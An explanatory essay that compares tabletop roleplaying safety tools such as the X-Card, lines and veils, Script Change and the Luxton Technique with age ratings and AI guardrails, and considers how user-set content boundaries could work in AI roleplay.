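# Tabletop Roleplaying Safety Tools and Age Ratings as Models for User-Set Boundaries in AI Roleplay

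## What do tabletop safety tools, age ratings and AI guardrails each do?

Roleplaying games let people act out characters in an invented world, which may include torture, terror or sex that a participant does not want. Tabletop groups limit such material with safety tools, which are procedures for agreeing on, signaling or revising what their game may contain. Rating bodies give video games age ratings, which are labels that state the youngest age a game suits and why. Companies that run AI characters build in guardrails, which restrict what the software will write.

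Playing the same scene three ways shows the differences. A party of adventurers has caught a cultist who knows where his cult is holding a kidnapped child, and they plan to make him talk.

Four friends play the scene at a table, and one of them, the game master, speaks for the cultist. A player announces that her character is holding a poker in the fire. Another player, who has gone quiet, taps the X-Card, a card marked with an X that any player can touch to have content removed without giving a reason. The game master skips to the next morning, when the cultist has talked and the party knows where to go.

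Larian Studios' 2023 video game *Baldur's Gate 3* also has an interrogation scene, in which the player chooses lines of dialogue that determine how to hurt a prisoner. The choices include a hot poker to the thigh and the removal of a toenail, and most of the violence happens off-screen while the prisoner reacts, according to a summary from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) that Insider Gaming quoted before the release. Larian's staff made all of these options before any customer saw them. The ESRB, which rates games in North America, lists blood and gore, intense violence, nudity, strong language and strong sexual content on its page for the game. A player who finds the scene unbearable can stop playing, but the scene and the label stay the same for everyone else.

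In a game with an AI character, the software writes the cultist's lines during play, in response to whatever the player types. She can try kindness, a bribe, the poker or anything else. If she types "stop", she may be giving an order as her character or making a request as herself, and the reply depends on how the software interprets it. If she asks for more gore than the company allows, the character may refuse, or the reply may break off.

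### Why nobody can check a tabletop game in advance

A tabletop roleplaying game is a story that a group tells aloud under shared rules. Each player usually controls one character. The game master (GM) describes the world and plays everyone else in it, the non-player characters (NPCs). In Dungeons & Dragons, the oldest and best-known of these games, the GM is called the Dungeon Master. D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, a chapter of the game's official rules, breaks play into a loop in which the GM describes a situation, the players say what their characters do, and the GM describes what happens, which leads to the next decision. Dice often settle actions whose outcome is uncertain. The chapter also lists many jobs for the GM, including actor, referee and improviser, and recommends four to six players in addition to the GM.

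A published adventure determines only part of what happens in play. For *Story Improvisation in Tabletop Roleplaying Games*, Acharya, Mateas and Wardrip-Fruin (2021) interviewed seven GMs about how they prepare and run their games. All seven planned material ahead, and all had to work around players who might ignore it. One said that if the players rushed off to kill the villain long before he was ready, he would work out where the villain would be at that hour, what weaknesses the players could exploit and who would take over afterwards, then continue from there. Seven volunteers from one university's circle are a small sample, but the finding hardly needs a larger one. A reviewer could read an entire printed adventure and still not know what a particular group will hear when they play it.

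Knowing the plot would not be enough anyway, because people differ in what distresses them. John Stavropoulos, who invented the X-Card, explains in his guide to it, *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, that a terrible car accident left him with a trauma. It is set off by certain kinds of snowstorm, which no reviewer would think to flag, rather than by cars or accidents. He also describes a player who was trying to quit cigarettes and felt uncomfortable when an NPC smoked. Stavropoulos still advises GMs to announce broad categories such as gore or sex before anyone agrees to play, and he treats the card as a way to catch what the announcement misses.

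Another reason for caution is what players call bleed, when feelings pass between a player and their character in either direction. The designer Emily Care Boss coined the word in 2007, in a talk at the Finnish convention Ropecon. Bowman (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Bleed*, separates bleed-in, when the player's state affects the character, from bleed-out, when the character's experience affects the player. A player who has had a bad week at work may make her interrogator crueller than she had planned (bleed-in), and may still feel sick about it after the game (bleed-out). Bowman treats bleed as neutral. Some players seek it out and learn from it, and others say they have never felt it. Bleed is more likely when the character closely resembles the player.

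Bleed does not require another human being. Bowman notes that Annika Waern, a games researcher, applied the idea in 2010 to people who had fallen for NPCs in single-player video games, whose every line was scripted. Bleed can also affect the person running the game. Miguel Angel Bastarrachea Magnani, a philosopher who ran long campaigns as a GM, reports in *The RPG Self* that his players' private troubles seeped into the story and that playing so many characters affected him too. He understood this only years later, when he talked the campaigns over. His account is one man's recollection, set inside a Jungian theory that many psychologists would not accept. But the difficulty he draws from it does not depend on Jung, because people can hardly agree beforehand to an effect they do not notice while it is happening in the way they can agree to content they can name.

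### How an AI character works, and who sets its rules

An AI character runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words follow a given input. Such a model can play a cultist, a shopkeeper or a tax adviser, so a company uses a system prompt to narrow it to one role. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives along with the player's messages. For the interrogation, the company might instruct the model to play a captured cultist who is frightened but loyal, and not to describe injuries. These instructions make some replies much more likely than others, but they do not make any reply impossible.

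The model can also act as GM. In *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025) describe a game they built called ChatRPG. The player picks a setting and writes or chooses an opening, for instance that bandits have kidnapped a child from a nearby village, and the software narrates from there. They contrast this with older text adventures such as *Zork*, whose designers wrote every branch of the story beforehand. An AI game therefore shares the tabletop game's central difficulty, which is that its content does not exist until someone plays. Drawing on an earlier survey, Jørgensen and colleagues also warn that a language model acting as GM tends to comply too readily, so the player can pull the game far from its intended story. A human GM who dislikes the scene with the poker will probably steer away from it,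 but a compliant model may go on describing it.

So companies add filters, which are separate checks on what the player sends, what the model writes, or both. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that the model stops generating text when a filter blocks the response.

Up to three parties can set rules for the character: the developer that trained the model, the service or game studio that built a product on it, and the user. OpenAI publishes its version of this arrangement in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Studios and users cannot override the hard rules in it, but they can change the defaults by asking for something different. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of each. A hard rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb. The model also avoids abuse by default, but it should generally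 comply if a user asks to be insulted for fun.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and kept this division of labour. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The revision also puts more weight on judgment. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should judge well in situations that their instructions do not address, which is similar to what a GM does throughout a session. The document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI said in March 2026 that its released models did not yet fully match it.

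Google splits its controls in a similar way. Its Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, states that nobody using the service can modify or disable these protections. Developers can, however, choose how strictly their apps filter harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* page gives the example of a studio writing game dialogue, which may allow more content rated as dangerous because of the kind of game it is making.

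Google Cloud describes the thresholds as "user-configured", but by "user" it means the business that builds the app. Players can change the setting only if the studio puts it in a menu. Otherwise, the studio's choice is as fixed for them as one made by Google. A fixed guardrail is any restriction that the developer or provider sets and the user cannot change. A user-set boundary is a restriction that the user chooses and can tighten or loosen. The same limit on gore can be either one, depending on whether the studio lets players change it.

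### Who decides, when, for whom, and what follows a breach

| | Tabletop safety tool | Age rating | Fixed AI guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | The players and the GM | A rating body | The model developer, and the service or studio within the developer's limits |
| **When?** | Before, during and after play | Normally before the game goes on sale | Before release, with automatic checks during play |
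| **For whom?** | The people in that group | Everyone who might buy or play the game, sorted by age | Every user of the service, sometimes with stricter rules for minors |
| **What follows a breach?** | The group changes the scene, pauses or stops; a persistent offender may have to leave | Nothing inside the game | The model refuses, or a filter blocks the message or the reply |

They differ most in the last row. When a Dungeons & Dragons player signals that the game has crossed a limit, D&D Beyond advises the GM to thank the player, fix the scene and move on without a debate. If someone keeps spoiling the game for the others, the GM can ask that person to leave. These remedies depend on people who can see one another. D&D Beyond also suggests that a shy player let a friend give the signal for them, which isn't possible for a user alone with an AI character.

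A rating offers no remedy of this sort, because it is meant to inform a purchase before play begins. It can also affect whether a game is available to buy. Xbox's *Game Rating Information* explains that the ESRB's M label marks content that may suit people aged 17 and over, and that Microsoft does not support games with the stricter Adults Only label. Even for a finished game, the label covers only part of what a player may encounter. Alongside the age category and content descriptors, the ESRB attaches notices about interactive features, and the one on *Baldur's Gate 3* reads "Users Interact". This warns parents that strangers may talk to their child during play, but the ESRB cannot know what those strangers will say.

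Fixed guardrails operate during play and cover text that no one has seen before, which neither a label nor a printed adventure can do. But they fit individual users less well, because the company writes the same restrictions for a horror enthusiast and for someone who cannot bear snow, without consulting either. A user-set boundary looks attractive because it would let users set limits for themselves, as a tabletop group does, in software that can already act during a scene.

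### Who can be harmed

The attraction depends on who could be hurt. The cultist is fictional, so no one feels his pain, but the scene can still harm three groups of real people.

The user is the most obvious person at risk. She may frighten herself, or feelings from the interrogation may stay with her after the game, which roleplayers call bleed. Her own settings can help to the extent that she can predict what will bother her.

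Other participants are the people who share the scene, such as a quiet friend at the table or another player in an online game where several people talk to the same AI character. A player who enjoys gore cannot agree to it on their behalf. Under D&D Beyond's guidance, tabletop groups leave out any topic that makes a member feel unsafe, however much the others might enjoy it.

A player can consent to everything in a roleplay, but not on behalf of third parties who took no part in it. Suppose the player gives the cultist the name, face and home address of a former colleague, then posts the transcript. Or suppose the adventurers decide to poison the cult's well, and the player presses the AI for a recipe that would work on a real well and could poison the people who drink from it.

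Tabletop safety tools offer little to people outside the game. Bastarrachea Magnani describes consent in gaming as an agreement between the participants about what is safe, and an outsider can't join that agreement or tap a card to object. In tabletop games this omission seldom does much harm, since few GMs can explain how to make a working poison and most of what they say is soon forgotten. But a language model may supply far more chemistry than a GM could, in text that the player can keep and share.

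Many of the restrictions that companies refuse to make adjustable protect people other than the user. Google Cloud's non-configurable filters block child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information. OpenAI's hard rules largely target catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. Some fixed rules also protect the user, such as OpenAI's extra safeguards for under-18s. A proposal to let users negotiate their own boundaries therefore has to settle how many of today's fixed guardrails protect only people who are present and able to choose for themselves, and what should protect everyone else.

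## How do tabletop players agree on what a game may contain?

Tabletop groups have spent more than twenty years working out how players can set limits on a shared scene. They can agree on limits before play, when no one is under pressure from the story. During play, they need a quick way to change what is happening. Afterwards, they can discuss how it felt and adjust the next session.

The tools also differ in whether silence counts as consent. Under an opt-in rule, content stays out until every player has agreed to it, while under an opt-out rule it can appear until somebody objects. If torture is opt-out, for example, a scene can begin, and a player who minds has to speak up in front of friends who may be enjoying it.

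The table lists the main tools roughly in the order in which a group would meet them.

| Tool | Who can act? | Signal | What happens next? | Reason owed? | Opt-in or opt-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Session zero** | Everyone | Talk, out of character | The group settles tone, themes and limits | No | Both |
| **Consent checklist** | Each player | Green, yellow or red for each topic | The GM plans around the answers | No | Green opts in, red opts out |
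| **Line** | Anyone | Naming a topic | The topic stays out of the game | Usually not | Opt-out |
| **Veil** | Anyone | Naming a topic | It can happen, but nobody describes it in detail | Usually not | Opt-out of the detail |
| **X-Card** | Anyone | Tapping or lifting a card | The group edits the content out | No | Opt-out |
| **Script Change** | Anyone | "Pause", "rewind", "fast-forward" and others | The group stops, revises or skips the scene | No, but a rewind needs a target | Mostly opt-out |
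| **OK check-in** | Anyone worried about another player | An "O" made with the hand | The other player answers by hand and gets help if needed | No | Neither; it asks how someone is |
| **Lookdown** | Any player | A hand over the eyes | The others leave the player and character alone | No | Opt-out |
| **Open door** | Any player | Leaving | The others let them go without judgment | No | Opt-out of the game |
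| **Luxton Technique** | The affected player | Speaking openly | The others listen and meet the stated need | No, but the player may give one | The group opts in to the talk |
| **Debriefing** | Each player | Speaking in turn | The others listen | No; players may pass | Opt-in |
| **Stars and wishes** | Each player | One thing enjoyed, one thing hoped for | The group uses the answers to plan | No | Opt-in |

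### Before play

Many groups begin with a session zero, a meeting at which nobody plays a character. *Safety and Community Container Setting*, a textbook chapter on game design by Bowman, Diakolambrianou and colleagues, suggests using it to settle the tone, the themes and the balance between combat and story. Players can list what they would love to see as well as what they veto. A5E Tools, a rules site for a fantasy game, compares the meeting to a job interview. People who want incompatible games can find out and part ways before they start a campaign that might last a year.

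The GM also discloses what a game may contain. Bowman and colleagues distinguish a content advisory, which warns people about sensitive material, from an "ingredients list", which presents the same material as a feature and may attract some players while putting others off.

A checklist lets a shy player name a fear on paper instead of in front of the group. *Consent in Gaming*, a free 2019 guide by Reynolds and Germain, includes a widely used form that covers horror, relationships, social and cultural issues, and mental and physical health, with blank spaces for anything missing. Each player fills in a copy and returns it to the GM, marking topics green for enthusiastic consent or red to keep them out of the game. According to StartPlaying, a site for finding GMs, yellow marks topics that are fine offstage, and perhaps onstage if the player and the GM talk first. Players don't have to justify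 any answer.

The form also has a space for a film-style rating for the campaign, according to Gnome Stew's *Consent in Gaming Review*. *Script Change* (Sheldon, 2013), a toolbox last revised in 2023, lets a group rate each type of content separately, so the same game might be R for swearing and G for physical intimacy. The players use a rating body's labels but decide for themselves which ones apply.

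Sheldon also has the group fill in a shared sheet, without names, listing the topics that people want, dislike or cannot bear. Everyone can see that snakes are excluded, for example, but not who is afraid of them. If one player wants a topic that another cannot bear, it stays out.

The red and yellow grades resemble two older tools, lines and veils. A line keeps content out of the game, and a veil lets it happen without detailed description. If the group draws a line at torture, the adventurers have to get the cultist's secret some other way. If they draw a veil over it, the GM says that the cell door closes and then reports what the cultist confessed.

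Sources disagree about when the designer Ron Edwards introduced lines and veils. *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* (Haarman, 2024), a research journal editorial, gives 2005. *The Discourse of Player Safety in the Forge Diaspora, 2003-2013* (White, 2020) traces them to *Sex and Sorcery*, a 2003 supplement to Edwards's game *Sorcerer*. The earlier date must be right, because White also cites a 2004 discussion titled in part "Lines, Veils" on the Forge, an online forum where independent designers discussed one another's games from about 2000 until 2012.

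Edwards wanted groups to be able to play emotionally intense and sexually explicit stories without mistreating one another. He reasoned that nobody monitors a private game except the people playing it, so they have to set its limits. He thought that in a group that functions well, the most sensitive person draws the line. He found veils subtler, because when two players describe their characters having sex, the description can affect how the players get along with each other and with people who aren't there. He thought drawing the veil was generally safer, but allowed that an explicit scene could sometimes be cathartic.

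The 2004 discussion shows how two people might negotiate limits on a game's content. Emily Care Boss, who later coined the word "bleed", was trying out her romance game *Breaking the Ice* with another designer, Vincent Baker, on a long car journey. She planned for players to choose a film rating as the limit. Baker proposed PG. Boss objected that PG would feel like children's television given the troubled couple they had invented, and Baker pleaded for PG-13 because an R-rated game would scare him too much.

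One poster on the Forge argued in 2003 that pushing past another player's line might sometimes be acceptable, provided the person doing it admitted it and did not use their character as an excuse. Others doubted that people could draw lines accurately at all. On a related forum in 2010, a critic complained that players discover their real limits only when someone crosses them, and that having to list those limits beforehand makes players dig "trenches" around material they might have enjoyed.

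Stavropoulos, the inventor of the X-Card, describes a player in a comedy game who asked for no non-consensual sex and then had her own character attempt a sexual assault. She had meant that nobody should do it to *her* character. A line sometimes has to specify who may do what to whom, and few people think to say so in advance.

In 2006, Meguey Baker, another designer in this circle, wrote about what players expect of each other when a game becomes painful. Under the principle she called "Nobody Gets Hurt", players know one another's lines and agree not to cross them. Under "I Will Not Abandon You", they expect to push each other's buttons and promise to stay engaged when that happens. Forge regulars often treated these as rival styles of play, but Baker later told White that she had meant them to work together. Players start out intending that nobody gets hurt, and "I Will Not Abandon You"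 helps them look back on whether they stood by one another. She warned against proposing "I Will Not Abandon You" as a rule to strangers, since someone could use it to keep a person in a scene that had become unbearable.

Because players invent the story as they go, a group also needs tools for use during play. Gnome Stew's *Safety as Risk Management* uses terms from project planning to classify lines and veils as mitigation, which lowers the chance of problems, and the X-Card as a contingency plan for when problems happen anyway.

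### The X-Card and the speech that goes with it

Stavropoulos organized games at conventions, where people often play with strangers. He told White that he created the card mainly in response to surveys of those players. Even when someone voiced a concern, the GM decided how seriously to take it, and some GMs ignored it. In Rascal's *The X-Card was created because Dave didn't like the vibe*, the designer James Mendez Hodes remembers being at the table when the first X-Card appeared, during a Wednesday night game at Stavropoulos's place in Queens.

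The card takes that decision out of the GM's hands, because nobody rules on whether an objection is a good one.

Stavropoulos, who published his guide in 2013, considers the speech that introduces the X-Card more important than the card itself, and he explains its wording line by line. It opens with "I'd like your help", which makes setting limits a shared job. The GM then mentions "anything" that makes "anyone" uncomfortable. Stavropoulos chose "anything" to avoid prejudging what upsets people, and he moves from "you" to "anyone" and "we" to keep attention on the group. He draws the X while he talks and lifts the card to show how easy it is to use.

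"You don't have to explain why" means that the person who taps doesn't have to argue for their needs, while "It doesn't matter why" means that nobody else may question the boundary. The GM also promises that anyone can call a break and talk privately, because removing the content may not be enough. During one game, Stavropoulos acted out turbulence on a plane, and a player began to fear that it would bring back a past trauma. He stopped as soon as he could, but the group had to end the game and look after the player.

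The GM then admits that the card sounds funny and adds that "usually I'm the one who uses the X-card". Stavropoulos makes sure this is true. Early in the session, he lifts the card on himself if he gets carried away describing a gory fight, so players see someone use it without embarrassment before they need it. He also moves the card closer to less confident players.

Near the end, the GM asks whether everyone consents to using the X-Card or would prefer another tool. This question seems to be a later addition, since in the 2013 wording that White quotes, the GM goes straight from a joke about needing protection "from all of you" to a closing appeal to make the game fun. Stavropoulos now wants players to give enthusiastic consent to the tool itself or, where asking is impractical, to be told in advance which tools the game will use.

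His other revisions mostly correct misunderstandings of the card. It only lets players opt out, so not touching it doesn't mean a player has agreed to everything else, and the group still has to discuss content before play. Players also can't answer a complaint after the game with "but you didn't use the X-Card". Some people will not feel able to use it, and Stavropoulos tells the others to listen to them anyway.

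Stavropoulos also advises using the card early and for small things, such as comic elves turning up in a realistic horror game. He has seen hundreds of uses and reports that people reach more readily for the card once they have practised with it, though some GMs worry that trivial uses will weaken it for emergencies. Small uses also protect privacy, because when players tap the card for elves, a tap no longer reveals that somebody has a painful history.

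Stavropoulos adds that the card is not a safe word and that players should not use it to push boundaries. In sexual roleplay, a safe word can let partners carry on through apparent protests until one of them says it. A tabletop player who treated the card that way would keep making the scene worse until somebody tapped it. Vincent Baker raised a related worry in 2013, that the card might subtly provoke people and make a game less safe. Stavropoulos accepts that players may go further when they know the card is there, but says he has rarely seen this happen.

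Finally, he suggests two signals for players who don't want to ask for content to be removed. A player can flag a scene, which means saying that it makes them nervous without asking for a change, or ask to replace the content with something they name. If nobody can tell what the player objected to, the GM calls a break and asks them in private.

The card met fierce resistance. At Gen Con, a large American games convention, a prominent Forge member tore one up in front of Stavropoulos. White attributes part of the quarrel to the fact that most of the critics he read imagined a stable group of friends who could simply talk, while Stavropoulos was designing for strangers. Vincent Baker had argued that any competent designer would already have built in whatever the card did, or deliberately left it out. He has since changed his mind and thinks players need tools they can carry from game to game.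 He told White that designers should still build in their own, because they can't count on players to bring any. According to Haarman, the revised Dungeons & Dragons has a version of the card in which players cross their arms in an X.

### Rewinding, checking in and leaving

After removing something, the group still has to decide what happened in the story. Sheldon's Script Change has more precise commands for this, borrowed from video players. "Pause" halts play, "fast-forward" skips the description but keeps the event, and "rewind" goes back to an earlier point so that the group can play the scene differently. If the group fast-forwards past the poker, the adventurers have still tortured a man and must live with it, whereas a rewind undoes the torture.

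The player who calls a rewind need not explain why, but should identify the content so that the others know what to revise. That player also makes the final decision on whether the discarded version stays in the story in some form, perhaps as a dream, or disappears. Sheldon insists that the group should not pretend the moment never happened at the table, even if it is cut from the story.

A player calls "frame-by-frame" when they want to attempt difficult material slowly. The group pauses now and then to ask whether that player is still all right. This is closer to opting in than the other commands are, because the player agrees to go on in small steps and can withdraw at each one.

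Live-action roleplay, or larp, in which players physically act out their characters, has contributed quieter signals. Koljonen (2020), in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals*, describes the OK check-in, the tap-out and the lookdown. For a check-in, a player forms an "O" with one hand, and the other person replies with a thumb up, a flat hand or a thumb down. Anything but a thumb up may lead to an offer of help or a walk outside. Players can check in while the scene continues. By Night Studios' *OK Check-In* points out that the person asking can then carry on with an intense scene without worrying. The check-in also lets someone else act first, which matters because most of the other tools rely on the person in difficulty to do so.

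To tap out, a player taps a co-player's arm twice, and the co-player should let up. A player uses the lookdown, a hand held over the eyes, to ask others not to interact with them or their character. The other players should not follow up afterwards either, since some people who are struggling want company and others want to be left alone.

Some larps use in-character dialogue as a safety signal. A player might say "I miss the safety of my home village" to ask for a gentler scene. Bowman and colleagues warn that a co-player may take this for an ordinary line and keep going. A card, a gesture or the words "off-game" avoid this confusion because they are clearly not part of the character's speech or actions.

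Players also have to agree on what a signal means. Stavropoulos describes an O-Card, which Kira Magrann invented so that players could ask for more of something they liked. In another set of cards, which StartPlaying describes, the O calls for a group check-in before the scene goes on. A player used to the second meaning could use the O during a torture scene to check on everyone, and a group used to the first would take it as a request for more torture.

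If all this fails, a player can leave at any time without explanation, under a rule called the open door. Shaw and Bryant-Monk's *TTRPG Safety Toolkit* credits the rule to the Norwegian larp designer Eirik Fatland. Bowman and colleagues think it is kind for a player who leaves to let the facilitator know later that they are all right. Many people only need a short break and come back. Sheldon's version, the eject button, also covers players whose group ignores the other tools. Leaving still works in that case because it doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

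### The Luxton Technique

The freedom not to explain was a problem for P. H. Lee, a roleplayer with post-traumatic stress disorder, who published an alternative, the Luxton Technique, in 2017. Haarman reports that lines and veils and the X-Card triggered trauma reactions in Lee, who would not play at tables that used them. The rule against asking questions resembled the way abusers silence people. Meguey Baker similarly told White that children in an abusive home learn to act as though nothing happened and move on, and that even talking about the X-Card made her anxious.

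*Holding Space for Trauma at the Table*, a discussion on a roleplaying forum, quotes Lee's argument at length. Lee writes that most tools aim to deal with the interruption and return to normal play. But once something has triggered a trauma, removing the content cannot undo the traumatic experience the person is already having. The group can still influence whether that experience does further damage or helps the person heal. In Lee's view, denial and pressure to return to normal do damage, while acknowledgment and letting the person help shape the story support healing.

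The technique therefore starts before play, when the group talks about possible triggers and how it will respond to them. *Three Simple Ways to Play It Safe*, by Chaffee, summarizes what a player can do if one comes up: stop the game, talk about the trigger, state a need, and also take control of the story. In the interrogation, the player might tell her friends why the scene is hard for her and then decide that the prisoner breaks free and is never caught again. She doesn't have to give a reason, but if she wants to, her friends have to listen. This is close in spirit to "I Will Not Abandon You".

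Listening can be hard on the other players, though, and they may not have agreed to it. In *We Are Not Therapists* (2018), someone who had roleplayed for almost two decades recalls people steering games toward their own trauma and then unloading it on the other players without asking. A therapist who joined the forum discussion had seen six to eight people at a time become distressed in therapy groups when one member went into detail. The therapist suggested that players could say something had triggered them without recounting their history, but wondered whether even that limit would make Lee feel shut out.

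Lee's testimony is good evidence that a no-questions rule can hurt some players, but weaker evidence that a gaming group can provide a healing experience. The therapist doubted that even a professional at the table could provide one. Bowman and colleagues place the technique in high-trust groups where everyone has agreed to do this kind of work. Stavropoulos now warns in his guide that the X-Card could remind someone of gaslighting, in which an abuser insists that real events never happened, and he gives this as a reason to ask before using it.

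### After play

After an intense game, players may need help to stop being their characters. Bowman and colleagues recommend de-roling, a small ritual such as taking off a costume or saying "I was Hathor, I am now Linda". Debriefing follows, though not everyone is ready to talk straight away. In a structured debrief, players take turns answering the same question, with roughly equal time, and anyone can pass. The facilitator discourages replies so that people can describe their own experience without having to defend it.

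In stars and wishes, a lighter tool designed by Lu Quade, each player names a star, something they enjoyed, and a wish, something they would like to see in a later session. A wish can therefore change the direction of a game without anybody having to complain. Sheldon prefers to separate praise from criticism, with a strictly positive "highlight reel" and an optional "wrap meeting" for the rest.

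### One interrogation from session zero to debriefing

Suppose Maya is the GM for the group that captures the cultist. At session zero, she tells Tom, Ines and Sam that the campaign will involve a kidnapping and perhaps torture. Tom and Sam mark torture green on their checklists. Ines marks it yellow, and marks harm to children red. Maya writes a sheet that rules out harm to children and puts torture behind a veil, without naming any player. She keeps the kidnapped child in her plot, but decides the cult is treating him well. Everyone agrees to use the X-Card.

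Three sessions later, Tom's character heats the poker. Tom has forgotten about the veil and starts describing the smell, so Ines taps the card. Maya thanks her but cannot tell whether Ines objects to the smell or to the whole scene, so she calls a break and asks her privately. Ines says she no longer wants the party to torture anyone, and Maya does not ask why.

Skipping to the next morning would spare Ines the description, but the torture would still have happened. So they rewind to the moment before the poker, and Ines suggests that the adventurers find a letter proving that the cult plans to kill its own messenger. Maya has the cultist read it and change sides. The party learns where the child is, and the adventure goes on.

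In the debrief, Tom apologizes for missing the veil, and Ines passes. She gives her star to the cultist's change of heart, and Sam wishes for more enemies the party can persuade. Before the next session, Maya moves torture from the veils to the lines. Ines's yellow was honest when she gave it, and the group let her change it rather than treat it as a promise.

### What software could copy

Software could reproduce much of this. It could store a graded setting for each topic, with a middle level that allows an event but not its description. As the example of the player in the comedy game suggests, the settings could also distinguish what may happen to the user's character from what that character may do to others. A user could withdraw consent in the middle of a scene by pressing a button outside the dialogue, and the program would not need to ask why.

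Repairing the story would take more work. Besides deleting the reply about the poker, a program would have to determine whether the user wanted a rewind or a fast-forward, and keep later scenes consistent with that choice. For example, a rewind would have failed if the cultist limped in with burns the next day. But Sheldon's rules are explicit enough for a designer to start from.

Other parts of the practice happen through conversation. Maya had to ask what the tap meant without pressing Ines to justify herself. At session zero, friends may find that they want different games, and in a debrief they may learn that someone was unhappy for hours without touching the card. Haarman observes that most safety tools only convey information, and that what people do with it depends on how they care for one another.

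For Meguey Baker, the original safety tool is noticing that a friend at the table is uncomfortable and being willing to stop the story because the friendship matters more. She puts this ahead of every card and checklist. Ines's friends could have seen that she had gone quiet even if she had never tapped the card. If a user stops typing because a scene has upset her, the software can't distinguish her silence from a break to make tea.

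## Do safety tools protect players?

Conventions, publishers and at least one marketplace have adopted safety tools, but it is hard to tell whether the tools prevent harm. Almost everyone who has written about them reports experience rather than measurements.

### Who has adopted them

RPG Alliance Con, a gaming convention, endorsed the X-Card for its 2025 event and promised cards to everyone who attended in person. Massey University in New Zealand reports that a staff member, Mark Kaneko, raised money online, with an initial goal of $500, to print illustrated X-Cards and give them away at conventions.

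StartPlaying requires GMs on its site to use at least one safety tool. Its help page for those GMs, *Safety Tools*, gives a commercial reason as well as a moral one. It suggests thinking of the tools as "Player Retention Tools", because people who feel safe are more likely to come back.

Publishers now print the tools too. The revised Dungeons & Dragons includes a crossed-arms version of the X-Card. The *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* mentions *Van Richten's Guide to Ravenloft*, a 2021 horror book for the same game, as an example of detailed advice on handling horror responsibly. Groups whose rulebook lacks such advice can use the TTRPG Safety Toolkit. According to the Museum of Play's *Keeping the Adventure Fun for Everyone*, Shaw and Bryant-Monk created the toolkit in 2019 and have kept adding to it.

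None of this shows how many groups use the tools at home. *D&D 5E (2014) DM Survey results*, posted on the roleplaying forum EN World, found that Dungeon Masters gave mixed answers about whether they hold a session zero. A GM who follows StartPlaying's rule may still run a game in which nobody dares to tap the card.

### What researchers have measured

Testing whether the tools work would require comparing how players fare in groups that use them and in similar groups that don't. No published trial or survey appears to have done this. In her editorial for the special issue, Haarman writes that whether the tools "can actually limit possible harm remains unanswered".

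The closest survey, by Lasley and Ruiz Ezquerro (2026) in the International Journal of Role-Playing, measured how safe groups feel. The 415 Dungeons & Dragons players, recruited through online fan groups, rated statements about their latest campaign, such as whether the Dungeon Master was open to feedback and whether it was okay to make mistakes. Those who rated the Dungeon Master's handling of the group highly also tended to report more support from other players and a clearer shared idea of what the group wanted.

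That fits the view that safety depends heavily on how people treat one another. But the players gave all their ratings at one time, so we can't tell from the survey whether a good GM makes a group supportive or a supportive group rates its GM generously. None of the 32 statements were about safety tools or whether anyone had been hurt. The statement closest to the X-Card's purpose, about whether players fear being judged by the others, was left out of the final scales because it did not fit the statistical model well enough.

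Recruiting enough players does not seem to be the obstacle. *How Do Dungeon Masters and Players Contribute to the Needs Satisfaction* (McLaren, Oades and Deery, 2026), published in the same issue, reports a survey of 1,120 players about how the game meets or frustrates their psychological needs. A survey about safety tools could presumably reach as many.

Deciding what to measure would be harder. In the special issue, Bowman and Hugaas (2025) analyzed 79 popular and 26 scholarly sources on psychological safety in roleplaying, including talks, interviews, articles and books. They describe safety as a perception rather than a fact, because players respond differently to the same rule. Some relax as soon as a GM introduces a tool, while others wait until they have seen the group respect it. Others feel less safe with explicit rules because they fear hurting someone by accident.

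Bowman and Hugaas sort play into three zones. In the green zone, players stay within their comfort zone and the risk is low. In the yellow zone, they are at their "growth edges", where the material is uncomfortable but they can still learn from it. The red zone is brink play, close to or beyond a player's hard limits, which some people seek out for its intensity. The zones differ from person to person, and one person's zones can change during a single evening. Torture might be green for Tom and red for Ines, and a calm scene in which a character recalls a dead parent could unintentionally push a recently bereaved player out of the green zone.

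If researchers judged safety tools by counting upset players, they would record a harrowing game as a failure even if everyone had wanted to play it. It would be more useful to ask whether players got the intensity they had agreed to and could stop when they wanted to.

The article describes opinion within Bowman and Hugaas's own community. They do safety work at larps, say openly that they are not unbiased, and focus on writers who already put players' safety ahead of the game. They also warn about survivor bias, since people who feel unsafe often leave and those who remain describe the group as safe. High-status players may also find the tools easier to use, because more people will back them up. If so, asking a club's regulars whether the X-Card works would produce too favorable an answer.

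### Players who stay in bad games

Femia (2025), also in the special issue, collected 303 stories from Reddit about "nightmare" GMs, those who had made a game stressful or emotionally painful in ways the players neither agreed to nor wanted. He left out posts under 100 words and posts in which the complaint had little to do with how the GM ran the game. He then coded the rest by theme, and a story could fall under several themes.

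| What the story reports | Stories, out of 303 |
|---|---|
| The GM was a stranger or casual acquaintance | 133 |
| The GM was controlling | 132 |
| The group communicated its expectations poorly | 76 |
| A player worried that complaining would ruin the game | 24 |
| The group discussed player safety | 7 |
| The group used safety tools | 3 |

Femia does not conclude from the last row that tools prevent nightmares, because he cannot tell whether the other groups had no tools or the posters just did not mention them. Reddit horror stories also leave out the games in which somebody tapped a card, the GM changed the scene and the session ended well. The sample can show how games fail, but not how often they fail or how many failures a tool prevented.

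Many of the posters stayed because they badly wanted to play. GMs are in short supply, and some players had accepted the first one who would take them. In principle they could use the open door, the rule that anyone may leave without explaining, but then they would have had no game. One player stayed out of concern for the GM's feelings. Another kept quiet because nobody else had complained.

Femia found that 58 of the 132 controlling GMs did not seem to have set out to upset anybody. They had a story in mind and forced the players through it, or gave a favorite character too much attention. A content checklist would do little about this. A player can mark every topic green and still be miserable because the GM ignores her decisions.

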